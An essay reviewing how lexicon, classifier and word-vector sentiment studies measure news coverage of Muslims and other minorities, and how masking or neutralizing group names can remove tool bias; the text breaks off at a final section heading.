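For the 2018 study, Bleich and van der Veen collected 853,839 articles that named one of four religions or its followers. The articles appeared in 17 American newspapers between 1996 and 2015 and averaged about 930 words.

| | Muslims | Hindus | Jews | Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of articles | 236,066 | 19,645 | 245,501 | 352,627 |
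| Average score, whole articles | −0.832 | −0.057 | 0.050 | 0.176 |
| Articles with three or more mentions | −0.920 | −0.215 | −0.016 | 0.131 |
| Only the sentences that name the group | −1.102 | −0.022 | 0.060 | 0.347 |
| Articles with an extremism word | over 48% | under 24% | under 17% | under 6% |

The paper gives −0.131 for Catholics in the third row. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because the paper describes the drop from 0.176 as slight.

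The average article about Muslims was more negative than 81 percent of the reference corpus. Hindus are the most useful comparison, because they make up a similar share of the American population and are also a non-Christian minority who mostly do not identify as white. Coverage of Hindus often concerns riots and violence in South Asia, yet it scored close to the newspaper average.

Some of the paper's sample sentences show that these scores can have little to do with attitudes. A sentence about food kits "acceptable to the Muslim diet" scores 2, presumably because it mentions vitamins and nutrition. A sentence about a Muslim man charged with setting fire to a mosque scores −2.

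### How much a group's name could contribute

The main texts of the American and British papers do not mention removing group names from the lexicons. Two of the eight lists are especially suspect. labMT includes common words whether or not they are emotionally charged, so it is likely to list the names of large religions. The NRC lexicon labels "black" as negative. The code for MultiLexScaled is public, so researchers can look up "Muslim", "Islam", "Catholic" and "black" in its lists before relying on the results.

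Even without those entries, the published averages limit how much the names can affect the scores. An entry for a name shifts the score of a 25-word sentence that uses the name once about 9.3 times as much as it shifts the score of a 930-word article that uses the name four times.

The sentences that name Muslims score 0.27 lower than the whole articles. Suppose the name causes this entire difference, and the other words in those sentences are as negative as the rest of the article. If x is the shift in the article's score, then

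9.3x − x = −0.27, so x ≈ −0.03

On these assumptions, the name accounts for 0.03 of the 0.83 by which articles about Muslims fall below the norm. It could account for more if the other words in those sentences were more positive than the rest of the article, but even if they were half a standard deviation more positive, x would be only −0.77 / 8.3 = −0.09. To produce the whole −0.83, the name would have to lower the sentence scores by 7.7, and the words around it would have to be extremely positive to bring the average back up to −1.1.

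Four mentions per article is a guess, though probably not too low. *Report on Media Portrayals* (Bleich, Chugh and colleagues, 2020) found that only 34 percent of articles mentioning Muslims in 2019 did so three or more times. Fewer mentions would make the article's shift even smaller.

The result for sentences is much less secure. Bleich and van der Veen found that the sentences scored lower than the articles, and they take this as a sign that coverage is more negative the closer it comes to the group's name. That may be right, since words like "radical" and "militant" often appear next to "Muslim". But a single lexicon that scored "Muslim" at −1 would produce almost exactly the same difference, about 0.30 with the illustrative values from the earlier size calculation.

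Their sample sentences are mixed evidence on whether "Muslims" has a negative entry in the lexicons. "Separately Bosnian Muslims rallied yesterday to demand to return to a Serb-held town" scores −1, although it contains no strongly negative word. A sentence in which a correspondent recalls years spent close to Muslims "as a colleague and friend" scores only 0. A negative entry for "Muslims" could explain both scores. But "I am talking about the major world religions Judaism, Islam, and Christianity" also scores 0, and a single lexicon with "Islam" at −1 would lower the score of this 12-word sentence by about 0.7, unless positive entries for the other religions offset it. However, "Islam" and "Muslim" may have different entries.

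Setting every group name to neutral in all eight lexicons, while still counting the names as words, and scoring the same sentences again would settle the question. If the average for Muslims rose from −1.102 to about −0.83, the name caused the extra negativity. If the average hardly moved, other words in the sentences caused it. Catholics need the same test, because sentences that mention them score 0.17 higher than articles that do, and a positive entry for "Catholic" could be the reason.

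The estimate of 0.03 covers only the names. Other words connected with a group, such as "mosque" or "Iraq", also appear outside the sentences that name it, so comparing sentences with articles does little to measure their effect. labMT rates "Iraq", and a low rating would lower the score of every article about the Iraq war, many of which mention Muslims. The rescoring should therefore be repeated with a longer list of words for places, buildings and clothing.

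### Extremism and foreign news as explanations

Bleich and van der Veen used regressions to test whether coverage of Muslims is negative because so much of it concerns terrorism and war. Without controls, articles mentioning Muslims scored 0.951 lower than articles mentioning the other three groups. The gap shrank to 0.654 when they controlled for extremism, foreign news, tabloid format, the newspaper's political leaning and publication after September 11, 2001.

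The coefficient for extremism was −0.640, so an article about Muslims that didn't mention extremism had about the same expected score as one about Jews, Hindus or Catholics that mentioned terrorists or fanatics. The researchers consider this conclusive evidence that negative events can't explain the gap.

The controls are too coarse to support such a strong conclusion. An article counted as being about extremism if it contained any word built on one of five stems, such as those of "terrorist", "radical" and "fanatic". The adjustment is therefore the same for an article that calls a priest's politics radical once and an article about a bombing that uses "terrorist" fifteen times. If articles about Muslims are more often of the second kind, the figure for Muslims still includes part of the effect of terrorism news. Repeating the analysis with a longer list of stems gave similar results, but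 it still recorded only whether an article contained any of them.

The control for foreign news has a similar weakness. An article counted as foreign only if it named a foreign country or capital and no American place. The list of American places included every state, so a report from Baghdad that mentioned "Washington" presumably would not count. Only 11 percent of articles about Muslims counted as foreign. Yet in the project's 2019 report, Bleich and colleagues attribute the negativity of coverage of Muslims mainly to reporting on foreign conflict zones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the 2018 claim that events don't account for the gap.

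The words in the extremism control are themselves negative, so they help produce the score that the control is supposed to explain, but this is a minor problem. With the same illustrative values as before, one use of "terrorist" lowers the score of a 930-word article by about 0.07, even if all eight lexicons list it at −1. It would take nine such words to lower the score by 0.64, so most of the difference must come from other words in these articles, such as those for deaths and attacks.

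Controlling for these words can also remove part of the difference in how newspapers treat minorities. If newspapers are more likely to call a Muslim politician "radical" than a Hindu one with similar views, that word choice is part of how they treat Muslims, but researchers who control for the word would attribute it to the subject of extremism.

A more telling comparison uses only articles without any of the five stems. Bleich and van der Veen picked the conditions most favourable to Muslims: articles that contained no extremism words, were not set only abroad, and were published after 9/11 in a conservative, non-tabloid newspaper. (Conservative papers in their sample were slightly more positive.) Under these conditions, the averages were −0.256 for Muslims, 0.556 for Catholics, 0.571 for Jews and 0.779 for Hindus.

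Lexicon scores for "terrorist" and "radical" can't explain the remaining gap of at least 0.8, because neither word occurs in these articles. By the estimate above, the group names can't explain much of it either. Reports of wars, shootings and trials can still explain it, even if they contain none of the five stems. The gap is therefore a real difference in the language of the articles, but the regressions don't show whether it comes from the events or from the way journalists write about Muslims.

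### Before and after September 11

Coverage of Muslims in American newspapers became more negative after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only briefly. Van der Veen and Bleich (2021), in *What Did 9/11 Mean for U.S. Media Coverage of Muslims and Islam?*, extended their collection to 256,963 articles and found an average tone of −1.35 in the week after the attacks. The tone returned to its earlier level within about two months. The yearly average was −0.90 in both 1996 and 2016.

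Before the September 11 attacks, 23 percent of articles mentioning Muslims or Islam contained a word beginning with "terror". From then until the end of 2016, 44 percent did, and the number of articles also rose. The average sentiment score showed almost none of this change. It stayed roughly the same, perhaps because other violent news had dominated the earlier coverage.

In Britain, the tone changed lastingly only in the tabloids. Van der Veen and Bleich scored 318,437 articles from 1996 to 2016, and the average score was −1.07. The table gives separate averages for tabloids and other newspapers.

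| Newspaper | Before 9/11 | After 9/11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mirror* | −1.27 | −1.72 | −0.45 |
| *Sun* | −1.31 | −1.61 | −0.31 |
| *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* | −0.84 | −1.09 | −0.25 |
| All nine tabloids | −1.12 | −1.46 | −0.34 |
| *Guardian* | −1.01 | −0.85 | 0.16 |
| *Times* and *Sunday Times* | −0.82 | −0.94 | −0.12 |
| Broadsheets | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

A skewed entry for "Muslim" almost certainly did not cause the drop in the tabloids' scores. It could have done so only if the tabloids had begun to name Muslims much more often. If the word has the effect estimated from the American sentences, a 300-word tabloid article would need about 13 additional mentions to lower its score by 0.34.

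A change in subject could still explain the drop. In the American collection, the share of tabloid articles with a word for terrorism rose from 27 to 53 percent after the attacks. If British tabloids changed in the same way, they could have become more negative without writing any differently about a given event. Before the attacks, the *Guardian* scored lower than the *Mail*, probably because it printed more foreign news rather than because it was more hostile.

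Some tabloids are also more negative in general. Van der Veen and Bleich scored all articles in four newspapers to check the zero point of their scale. The *Mail* titles averaged between −0.17 and −0.26, depending on the years, and the *Sunday Times* between −0.07 and 0.20. The *Mail*'s coverage of Muslims scored about 0.85 below its own average, and the *Times* titles' coverage about 0.95 below theirs. The *Mail* therefore wasn't unusually negative about Muslims for a newspaper of its general tone. The study gives no such averages for the *Sun* and the *Mirror*, whose scores for Muslims are much lower. General tone doesn't explain the drop after 2001, because the *Mail*'s stayed almost the same while its coverage of Muslims fell by 0.25.

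The British study also shows that binary labels can mislead researchers. When van der Veen and Bleich reduced each article's score to "positive" or "negative", the tabloids and broadsheets looked almost alike after 2001. Tabloids had not printed many more negative articles, but their negative articles had become much more negative. The labels also made coverage seem to recover in 2002, although the scores show that it was worse that year than in the last three months of 2001.

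### Latinos, Africa and African Americans

Coverage of other groups is much closer to the newspaper average. The table includes the study of Africa, *Afro-Pessimist or Africa Rising?* (Bleich, Chugh and colleagues, 2020), and the annual report for 2020, *Report on Media Portrayals* (Bleich, Brown and colleagues, 2021).

| Articles mentioning | Years | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinos | 1996–2016 | 185,244 | 0.02 |
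| Africa | 1994–2018 | 139,012 | −0.14 |
| African Americans | 2019 | 6,350 | −0.08 |
| African Americans | 2020 | Just under 20,000 | −0.21 |

By comparison, coverage of Muslims averaged −0.76 in the 2019 report and −0.72 in the 2020 report. For 2018, Religion News Service gives a figure of −0.7, which Bleich called "striking".

Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 between the other groups call for more caution than the large gap for Muslims, because results vary by about that much between the researchers' own papers. The average for Muslims in American newspapers was −0.832 in the 2018 paper and −0.94 in the 2021 paper. The later paper added articles from 2016, but these averaged −0.90, and the roughly 21,000 additional articles would have had to average about −2.2 to lower the overall mean that far. Coverage of Latinos averaged 0.02 in one paper and was "modestly negative" in the other, for the same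 years. Something in the selection of articles or in the scoring must have changed, but switching from the American reference corpus to the joint British and American one would move the zero point by only about 0.02.

The finding on Latinos is still informative, because earlier research had described their coverage as mostly negative. That research used much smaller samples and concentrated on negative themes. Bleich and colleagues found words related to crime in 37 percent of the articles, and these articles scored 0.80 lower than the rest after controlling for other negative themes. Articles about achievement scored 0.53 higher and those about culture 0.46 higher, which balanced out the negative coverage.

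The method itself partly produces these effects. The word list for achievement includes "award", "excellence", "talent" and "wise", which sentiment lexicons are likely to score as positive. The researchers also chose the themes partly from words common in articles that already had positive scores. As a check, they read 50 sentences about achievement. Most were positive, but one was a complaint about a "lack of Latino talent".

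In the study of Africa, conflict had the largest effect, lowering scores by 0.57 after controlling for other themes. Individual stories also affected the average, which was −0.55 in October 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The average rose only from −0.16 in 1994 to −0.11 in 2018, which is little support for the idea that coverage of Africa has become more hopeful.

Lexicon entries are the most obvious concern in coverage of African Americans, because "black" is one of the search words in the 2020 report. If the program kept the NRC lexicon's negative label for "black", eight uses of the word in a 900-word article would lower the article's score by about 0.07, using the earlier illustrative values. That is a third of the 2020 average and almost all of the 2019 average.

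The two annual reports provide a rough check. The earlier one counts 6,350 articles about African Americans in 2019, while the later one implies about 12,000, presumably because its search added the word "Black". If the NRC entry had a large effect, the additional articles should have lowered the 2019 average, but it was −0.08 in the earlier report and −0.07 in the later one. This doesn't suggest a serious distortion, though the evidence is weak because articles that contain "African American" often contain "black" too.

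The drop to −0.21 in 2020 is easier to explain, because newspapers that year covered the murder of George Floyd and the protests that followed. Articles mentioning the police made up 44 percent of the total and averaged −0.57. Bleich and colleagues point out that many of these articles describe police violence and injustice, so their negativity is not primarily about African Americans as a group. The average tone score therefore fell in a year when much of the coverage was sympathetic.

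Coverage of crime alone doesn't explain the difference in average sentiment between articles about African Americans and those about Muslims. In 2020, words for law and order appeared in 70 percent of articles about African Americans and 71 percent of those about Muslims, yet the average for articles about Muslims was 0.51 lower. However, the law and order theme is broad, covering a court ruling on voting rights as well as a massacre.

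### German news without scores for group names

Researchers in Germany collected 697,913 articles that ten large news sites published between April 2017 and April 2018, and compared how the articles presented people from the countries that Germany's largest migrant groups come from. They used two methods to measure how strongly the language around each group's name expressed fear or admiration.

To measure explicit stigmatization, the researchers started with 14 words that signaled fear and 34 that signaled admiration in sentences that people had labeled. A program then gave weights to other words used in similar ways, so that "proud" counted toward admiration and "arrested" toward fear. A group's score was the average across all sentences that named it.

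This measure ignored all nouns, so neither a group noun such as "Tunisian" nor a topic noun such as "war" or "terror" could affect a group's score. This avoids much of what makes the American sentence scores hard to interpret. However, the program still counted verbs and adjectives such as "assassinated" and "anxious" as negative, even when they described victims.

To measure implicit stigmatization, the researchers trained word vectors on the articles and calculated how close each group's name was to words for admiration and to words for fear:

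association = (average similarity to admiration words − average similarity to fear words) / standard deviation of all these similarities

A negative result means the name appears in contexts more like those of the fear words, though the journalist may not have used any fear word in the same sentence.

Groups from poorer and culturally more distant countries did worse on both measures. Groups from countries with a larger share of Muslims and groups with many refugees in Germany did worse only on the implicit measure. The researchers suggest that journalists avoid openly negative statements about Muslims and refugees, but that prejudices they may not be aware of still influence their writing.

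The news itself could produce the same pattern. The implicit measure includes nouns, so a group whose country is at war will have a vector close to words for fear even if every journalist writes about its people with sympathy. The researchers could not check the implicit scores against human judgment, because someone would have to read the whole collection to judge its associations. The explicit measure is therefore the better guide to how individual sentences present a group, and it showed no additional hostility toward people from mainly Muslim countries.

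### Where the methods agree

The studies all found that Muslims appear in the news in unusually negative contexts. In *Covering Muslims* (2021), Bleich and van der Veen report the same pattern in Australia, Canada and Britain as in the United States. Those results all come from one tool, so they can't confirm that the tool is sound. The German word vectors are better confirmation because that method does not add up lexicon scores. It still depends partly on a lexicon, since the researchers drew their own list from sentences they found using the NRC lexicon's fear words.

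Human coders have also found more negative than positive coverage of Muslims, but their results look milder than the lexicon scores. Bleich and van der Veen cite a hand-coded study by Bowe, Fahmy and Matthes of stories about Muslims in 18 large American newspapers during one month of 2009. About 24 percent of the stories framed Muslims negatively and 4 percent positively, while most were neutral. A reader who knew only that the average article about Muslims is more negative than 81 percent of all articles would hardly guess that most stories were neutral.

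The methods also give similar results for what much of the coverage is about. In a study that Bleich and van der Veen cite, coders read British articles from 2000 to 2008 and classified almost half as dealing with terrorism or extremism. Bleich and van der Veen found a similar share in American newspapers using a word search.

The American and German studies disagree on whether journalists write with more hostility when they refer to Muslims directly. The American sentence scores suggest that they do, while the German explicit measure suggests otherwise. The studies differ in country, period and emotions measured, and the German one compared nationalities, not religions. The German measure also gave no weight to the nouns that name groups, whereas the American one may have counted them. That is a good reason to rescore the American sentences before drawing conclusions.

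None of these studies used a language model to label its articles. Van der Veen and Bleich avoided such models partly because they may associate some groups with negativity, although their main text doesn't raise the same concern about lexicons. A language model makes different mistakes from a lexicon, so it could be used to test the lexicon results. Researchers could ask it for the attitude toward Muslims in a sample of the American and British articles, once with the group's name visible and once with it hidden.

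## Removing the bias from the tool

The simplest fix is to stop the tool from scoring the group's name. In a lexicon, this means changing the name's entry, which takes a few minutes. Trained classifiers and language models have no such entry, so fixing them takes more elaborate methods, and the results are less certain.

### Neutralizing group names in a lexicon

A researcher can set the score of a group's name in the lexicon to zero, delete the name from the articles, or mask it by replacing it with a placeholder that the lexicon doesn't list. All three remove the name's own valence, but deletion also changes how the program scores the remaining words.

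Deleting identity terms shortens the text, which undoes the dilution they cause in headlines and short posts. But it also moves the remaining words closer together, which can disrupt the rules for negation. In "Not one Muslim leader condemned the attack", "not" is four words before "condemned", and VADER checks only three words back, so it leaves "condemned" negative. Deleting "Muslim" brings "not" within range, and VADER reverses the sign. For full-length articles, where dilution is negligible, a zero entry or a placeholder is safer.

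The DSPG Young Scholars Program project on soldiers' survey answers deleted "black", "white" and "negro". "Negro" was a common word in the 1940s, and the NRC lexicon gives it the same negative and sadness labels as "black". After the deletion, Black soldiers' answers still contained more words for anger and fear than white soldiers' answers, and fewer positive words, so the labels on those three words can't explain this difference. The project did not publish the scores from before the deletion, so readers can't tell how much the deletion changed the results. Black soldiers also wrote more about race, and describing segregation requires negative words that the deletion left in place.

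Phrases need more care than single words. Ungless and colleagues suggest a rule that "loving" should not count as positive within "same gender loving". Setting the score for "loving" to zero everywhere would also remove the positive score from "a loving father", where the word is praise.

### The revised NRC lexicon

Neutralizing a list of names leaves every other faulty entry in place. Zad and colleagues tried to correct the emotion labels of the whole NRC lexicon, in three steps:

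1. They split each word by part of speech, which produced 6,166 entries.
2. A program compared each entry with WordNet-Affect, a smaller lexicon that links WordNet's word senses to emotions. An entry passed if the word, a synonym or a word in its dictionary definition had an emotion there. This left 2,328 entries that were probably emotional and 3,838 that were uncertain.
3. Two of the researchers checked every entry by hand. They kept an emotion label on 1,957 of the first set and 1,729 of the second.

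Agreement with another lexicon was a poor test by itself, because almost half of the entries that failed it were emotional in the researchers' judgment.

The researchers tested each version of the lexicon by having an existing program use it to identify the emotion in 1,167 sentences from fairy tales by the Brothers Grimm, Hans Christian Andersen and Beatrix Potter. Human annotators had agreed on the emotion in each sentence. The program's F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.435 with the original labels, 0.460 with only the entries that passed the automatic check, and 0.484 after the manual check. The final version also did better when the researchers merged or left out rare emotions.

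This is good evidence that the revision removed noise, but it reveals little about how the tool treats words for minorities. Fairy tales rarely mention mosques or lesbians, so the gain probably came from corrections to ordinary words. The test covered six emotions, not positive and negative sentiment. Accuracy also remained low. When the program used the final version to label a sentence as disgust, it was right only 14 percent of the time.

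The published revision of Mohammad and Turney's lexicon has 5,916 entries and comes with the code for the fairy-tale test. To use the revision, a researcher must first run a program that identifies the part of speech of every word in the articles, and that program will make some mistakes. The researcher would still be wise to look up the group names in the revision, because it replaces the judgment of many raters with that of two researchers.

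### Averaging several lexicons

Averaging scores across lexicons is easier, since nobody has to decide which entries are wrong. It dilutes an error found in only one lexicon, but if all the lexicons score a word in the same wrong direction, the error remains.

Lexicons are likely to share errors for two reasons. Their makers copy from one another; MPQA, for example, combines earlier lists. Different raters also tend to have the same associations, which is why so many broad lexicons treat kinship words as positive. Averaging eight such lexicons won't stop "aunt" from making a report of an attack score as less negative.

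Averaging lexicons can also weaken correct entries. If only one lexicon lists a rare insult, averaging reduces the insult's effect just as it would a mistake's. Averaging works best when added to neutralizing the names, which removes errors whether they appear in one lexicon or in all of them.

### Ignore lists in commercial services

Ungless and colleagues suspect that Google and Amazon built a similar repair into their services. Google's tool gave a sentence exactly the same score whether it contained "straight", "gay", "queer", "asexual" or none of these words. A neural network is very unlikely to do this by chance, so the researchers infer that the company had set the system to ignore certain terms. Amazon's results showed the same pattern with a somewhat different list of terms, but IBM's did not. The researchers could not inspect the systems to confirm their explanation.

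The suspected lists covered common terms but missed rarer ones, and they had other gaps too. Google's tool still scored "bisexual woman" below "bisexual man" on average, so gender must have affected its scores. Amazon's tool gave some of its most positive ratings to sentences with "same gender loving", probably because of the word "loving".

An incomplete ignore list can distort an otherwise fair comparison. Suppose a service lowers the scores of texts that mention either of two religious minorities by the same amount, and its developers then add only the larger group's name to the ignore list. Coverage of the smaller group will look worse than coverage of the larger one, even if newspapers write about both in the same way. Researchers who use such a service should run a substitution test with every group name in their study, including the rare ones.

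### Balanced and term-swapped training examples

Anyone who trains a classifier can change the examples it learns from. Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to their toxicity classifier's training text. For each affected term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of examples containing that term down to the overall rate. They did this separately for short and long texts, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length.

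The repair reduced the differences in false alarms between terms by less than a third, and the differences in missed toxic comments by 16 percent. Overall accuracy, measured as the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, hardly changed, going from 0.960 to 0.959.

The new examples needed no hand labeling because nearly every Wikipedia passage is free of abuse (99.5 percent in a check of 1,000). For a sentiment classifier, people would need to label the new passages, because an encyclopedia article about a persecuted minority may describe many negative events in a calm tone.

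A related method swaps terms instead of searching for new text. The researcher copies each training example, replaces "gay" with "straight" or "Muslim" with "Jewish", and keeps the label. Garg and colleagues compared this with two other repairs for a toxicity classifier trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. One was masking, with a single placeholder for all the listed terms. The other added a penalty during training:

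total loss = ordinary training error + λ × average |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, x is a comment, x′ is the same comment with another identity term, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for a difference between the two scores. The penalty applies directly to that difference, whereas training on swapped examples only makes equal scores more likely.

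The table shows how far the toxicity scores of short, harmless comments moved, on average, when the identity term changed. The penalty figures are for λ = 5.

| Repair | Terms on the list | Terms left off the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Term-swapped examples | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Swapping barely helped. Masking and the penalty nearly eliminated the differences between listed terms, but no method helped much with terms that weren't on the list. All the methods had the same overall accuracy. But among comments that mentioned an identity, the classifiers with the smallest differences caught fewer of the toxic ones.

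Equal scores can also be equally wrong, as the toxicity scores for single sentences show. "Christian" was not on the list.

| Sentence | No repair | Swapped examples | Masking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

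The masked classifier learned to treat the placeholder as a sign of toxicity because many toxic comments contained a masked term. The rating of "Some people are straight" therefore changed from harmless to probably toxic. Masking also did not reduce the difference between the scores of the Muslim and Christian sentences, which was 0.42 before and 0.45 after, because only one of the two words was masked.

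Both problems can distort measures of news coverage. If a classifier gives the placeholder a negative score, masking will lower the scores of whichever group newspapers name more often. A list of identity terms that covers the minority but not the majority it is compared with can leave the bias as large as before.

### Adjusting word vectors

Some classifiers get their bias from word vectors rather than from labeled examples. *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2020) proposes changing the vectors of the identity terms for these classifiers.

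Nakeshimana, in *Identifying and Mitigating Unintended Demographic Bias in Machine Learning for NLP*, a lecture on their work, explains how they measured the problem. They trained a classifier like Speer's on word vectors, then had it estimate the probability that each identity term is negative. They converted these probabilities into shares that add up to 1 and measured how far the shares were from equal. A standard formula for this is

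bias = p₁ log(n p₁) + p₂ log(n p₂) + … + pₙ log(n pₙ)

where n is the number of terms and p is each term's share. If three terms have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the bias is 0.06 with natural logarithms. If all three have a probability of 0.9, the bias is zero. The measure thus detects differences between groups, but not a tool that scores every group as negative.

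The repair uses adversarial learning, in which two parts of a program train against each other. In outline, one part adjusts the vectors, and the other predicts from each adjusted vector whether the term leans positive or negative. Training continues until its predictions are little better than chance. The first part must also keep each vector close to its original position, so that the vector for "Mexican" stays similar to those for other nationalities.

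The researchers used template sentences to test the adjusted vectors in sentiment and toxicity classifiers. *Understanding and mitigating unintended demographic bias in machine learning systems* (Sweeney, 2019), the thesis behind this work, reports "substantial improvements in fairness". Nakeshimana is more guarded and calls the method "no silver bullet", because bias can enter at any stage from collecting text to making the final decision.

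Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, removed gender associations from word vectors and then used the vectors to train a classifier to identify people's occupations. The standard method for removing these associations could make the classifier more biased, because the remaining gender information was less noisy and so easier to use. A modified version reduced the bias and kept the classifier accurate.

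Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes from text data*, used adversarial training to remove information about a text's author from the vectors a classifier uses to represent the text. By the end of training, the adversary could only guess, but a new classifier trained on the same vectors could still recover some of the information. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, in *Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, found that this new classifier did poorly on fresh text, so it had relied partly on accidental patterns in one sample. Both studies concern a text's author rather than the people it describes, but they show that a measurement on the vectors can understate or overstate how much information remains, so the finished sentiment classifier needs its own substitution test.

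The method is also less useful now than in 2020, because current language models don't rely on one fixed vector per word.

### Invented names and prompt instructions

A researcher who uses a language model can reduce the bias by changing the article or the prompt. One option is to replace the names in the article with invented ones, which Elbouanani and colleagues used as a control. In most combinations of model and language, this made the sentiment labels more consistent and slightly more accurate, although some associations with gender and region remained. It also removes any information about the context that the model could have drawn from the original names.

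Changing the prompt is even easier, since a researcher can just add "Do not let the group's identity affect your rating." Experiments on other tasks suggest that such instructions are unreliable. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of prompt on questions about short passages involving social groups. Some passages did not contain the answer, so the right response was "Unknown". Others stated the answer clearly. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, an old model.

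| Prompt | Correct when the passage lacks the answer | Correct when the passage states the answer | "Unknown" when the passage states the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79% | 89% | 7% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 87% | 65% | 31% |
| Added phrase about bias | 93% | 53% | 44% |
| Step-by-step reasoning about bias | 98% | 71% | 27% |

The prompts improved results on passages without an answer, but much of the gain came from a general tendency to answer "Unknown", even where the passage settled the question. The equivalent in sentiment analysis would be a model that rates everything neutral, which would have a score shift of zero but produce useless ratings. A researcher who tries out a prompt should therefore check both that the shift shrinks and that plainly hostile or friendly sentences still get the right score.

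Newer studies also found that instructions are a weak way to reduce bias. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tested several published strategies, and none worked consistently across models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models scored 4,100 anonymised résumés that still contained subtle cultural clues. The researchers told four of the smaller models that "Identical candidates should receive identical scores." The average disparity between groups fell only from 0.067 to 0.061, and the groups that had done best still did best.

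A prompt can also change the overall tone without changing the differences between groups. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave models different personalities, such as a very agreeable one, and used VADER to score what they wrote about demographic groups. The scores for all groups tended to move together, while the gaps between them mostly stayed within sampling noise. The study examined models' writing rather than their ratings, but the same check applies to both, because raising a minority's average score does not remove the bias if every other group's average rises as much.

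None of these experiments had a model rate news about minorities, and the strongest current models may follow such instructions better. Until someone tests this, masking the text is the safer choice, because a word the model doesn't receive can't affect its rating.

### When the group's name carries meaning

The main objection to all these repairs is that a tool sometimes needs the identity term to interpret the rest of the text. Ungless and colleagues point out that "sickening" is high praise among some Black and Latino queer people, and that "fierce" is a compliment in drag culture. A model could interpret these words correctly if the text identified the speaker as a drag performer, but without that information it will probably score them as negative. Nearby identity terms also help to show whether a reclaimed slur such as "queer" is an insult or a neutral description.

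Sometimes a comment's toxicity depends on which identity term it uses. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", of which only the first is a familiar insult. Their classifier with the strong penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not solve the problem, because the classifier still learned to treat the terms alike in all comments.

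*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) proposes that a classifier should have to give equal scores only where the names of groups are interchangeable in a sentence. To identify these cases, a language model estimates how likely the sentence is with each group's name in it. On two datasets, this improved fairness more than other methods did and kept the classifier accurate.

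The objection is more serious for some tools and texts than for others. A basic lexicon scores each word separately, so it would score "sickening" as negative in "a sickening performance by a gay dancer" whether or not "gay" had been neutralized. Neutralizing a slur, however, removes a negative score that a researcher may want to keep. Drag slang, in which "sickening" is praise, is also rare in ordinary newspaper reports, though not in interviews or the queer press.

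A language model loses more useful information when identity terms are masked, even in ordinary news. If a columnist writes that Black residents "should go back to sitting at the back of the bus", anyone who knows the history of American segregation will recognize the hostility. With "Black" masked, the sentence could be a complaint about noisy passengers. Masking is therefore likely to hide some of the hostility that a study is meant to measure, especially when it is indirect.

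Selective masking would avoid some of this loss. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model removes identity details from users' questions only when they don't matter to the answer. People agreed with 98.8 percent of its rewritten questions. It sometimes removed necessary details, and sometimes kept unnecessary ones because they were related to the subject of the question. The second error would be a problem in a media study, because in articles found by searching for "Muslim", the word is nearly always related to the subject.

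### Clues that masking leaves behind

Other words can still identify a group after its name is masked. An article about "[GROUP] worshippers" at a mosque during Ramadan is obviously about Muslims, and first names, cities and clothing can be just as clear. Garg and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of masking, using the examples "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where the last word still identifies the religion if the first is masked. The résumé study shows that such clues can affect a model's scores even after anonymisation.

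A researcher can extend the list, but every addition removes some content. Replacing "mosque", "church" and "temple" with "place of worship" loses little. Masking "Baghdad" or "Gaza" hides where the news happened. Masking "terrorism" would remove the subject of the article, which is part of what the newspaper chose to report. A reasonable limit is to mask words that identify the group or its institutions and keep words for events and actions.

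A researcher can test how much a masked article still reveals by asking a language model to guess the group. If the model does no better than chance, the mask works. If it usually guesses correctly, clues remain in the text, though they may not affect the sentiment score. The researcher can test that directly by swapping the clues, for instance replacing "mosque" with "church" in sentences where both make sense.

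### Masking and rescoring a news corpus

The following procedure works with any tool that can process the articles again.

1. List every term for each group in the comparison, majority groups included. Start with the search words and add plurals, older names and spelling variants. Put phrases before single words, so that the program replaces "African American" before it looks for "American".
2. Check ambiguous words in a sample of articles. "Black" should be masked in "Black voters" but not in "black ice". Do this before converting the text to lowercase.
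3. For a lexicon, set the listed terms to zero and keep counting them as words. For a classifier or language model, replace them with a placeholder that fits the grammar, and use the same one for the group under study whichever group that is. Articles that name two groups need a second placeholder, or "Muslims thanked Christians" becomes a sentence about one group thanking itself.
4. Test the placeholder by inserting it into neutral sentences. If it moves the score, try another.
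5. Apply the same changes to the reference corpus and recompute its average, so that zero still means the tone of an ordinary article.
6. Score every article in its original and masked versions, and report the gap between groups for both.
7. Repeat with a longer list that includes buildings, clothing and typical first names.
8. Read some of the articles whose scores changed most, to see whether masking removed an error or part of the meaning.

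Suppose a lexicon gives a gap of −0.30 between two groups in the original articles, −0.24 with the names neutralized and −0.20 with the longer list neutralized. The names account for 0.06 of the original gap, which is error. The next 0.04 is also error if it comes from a faulty entry for "mosque", but if it comes from a word such as "martyr", the researcher has to read how the newspapers used it. The remaining −0.20 does not depend on any listed word, though it may still include the effects of topic words and of clues that the lists missed.

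## Correcting the estimate with human coding

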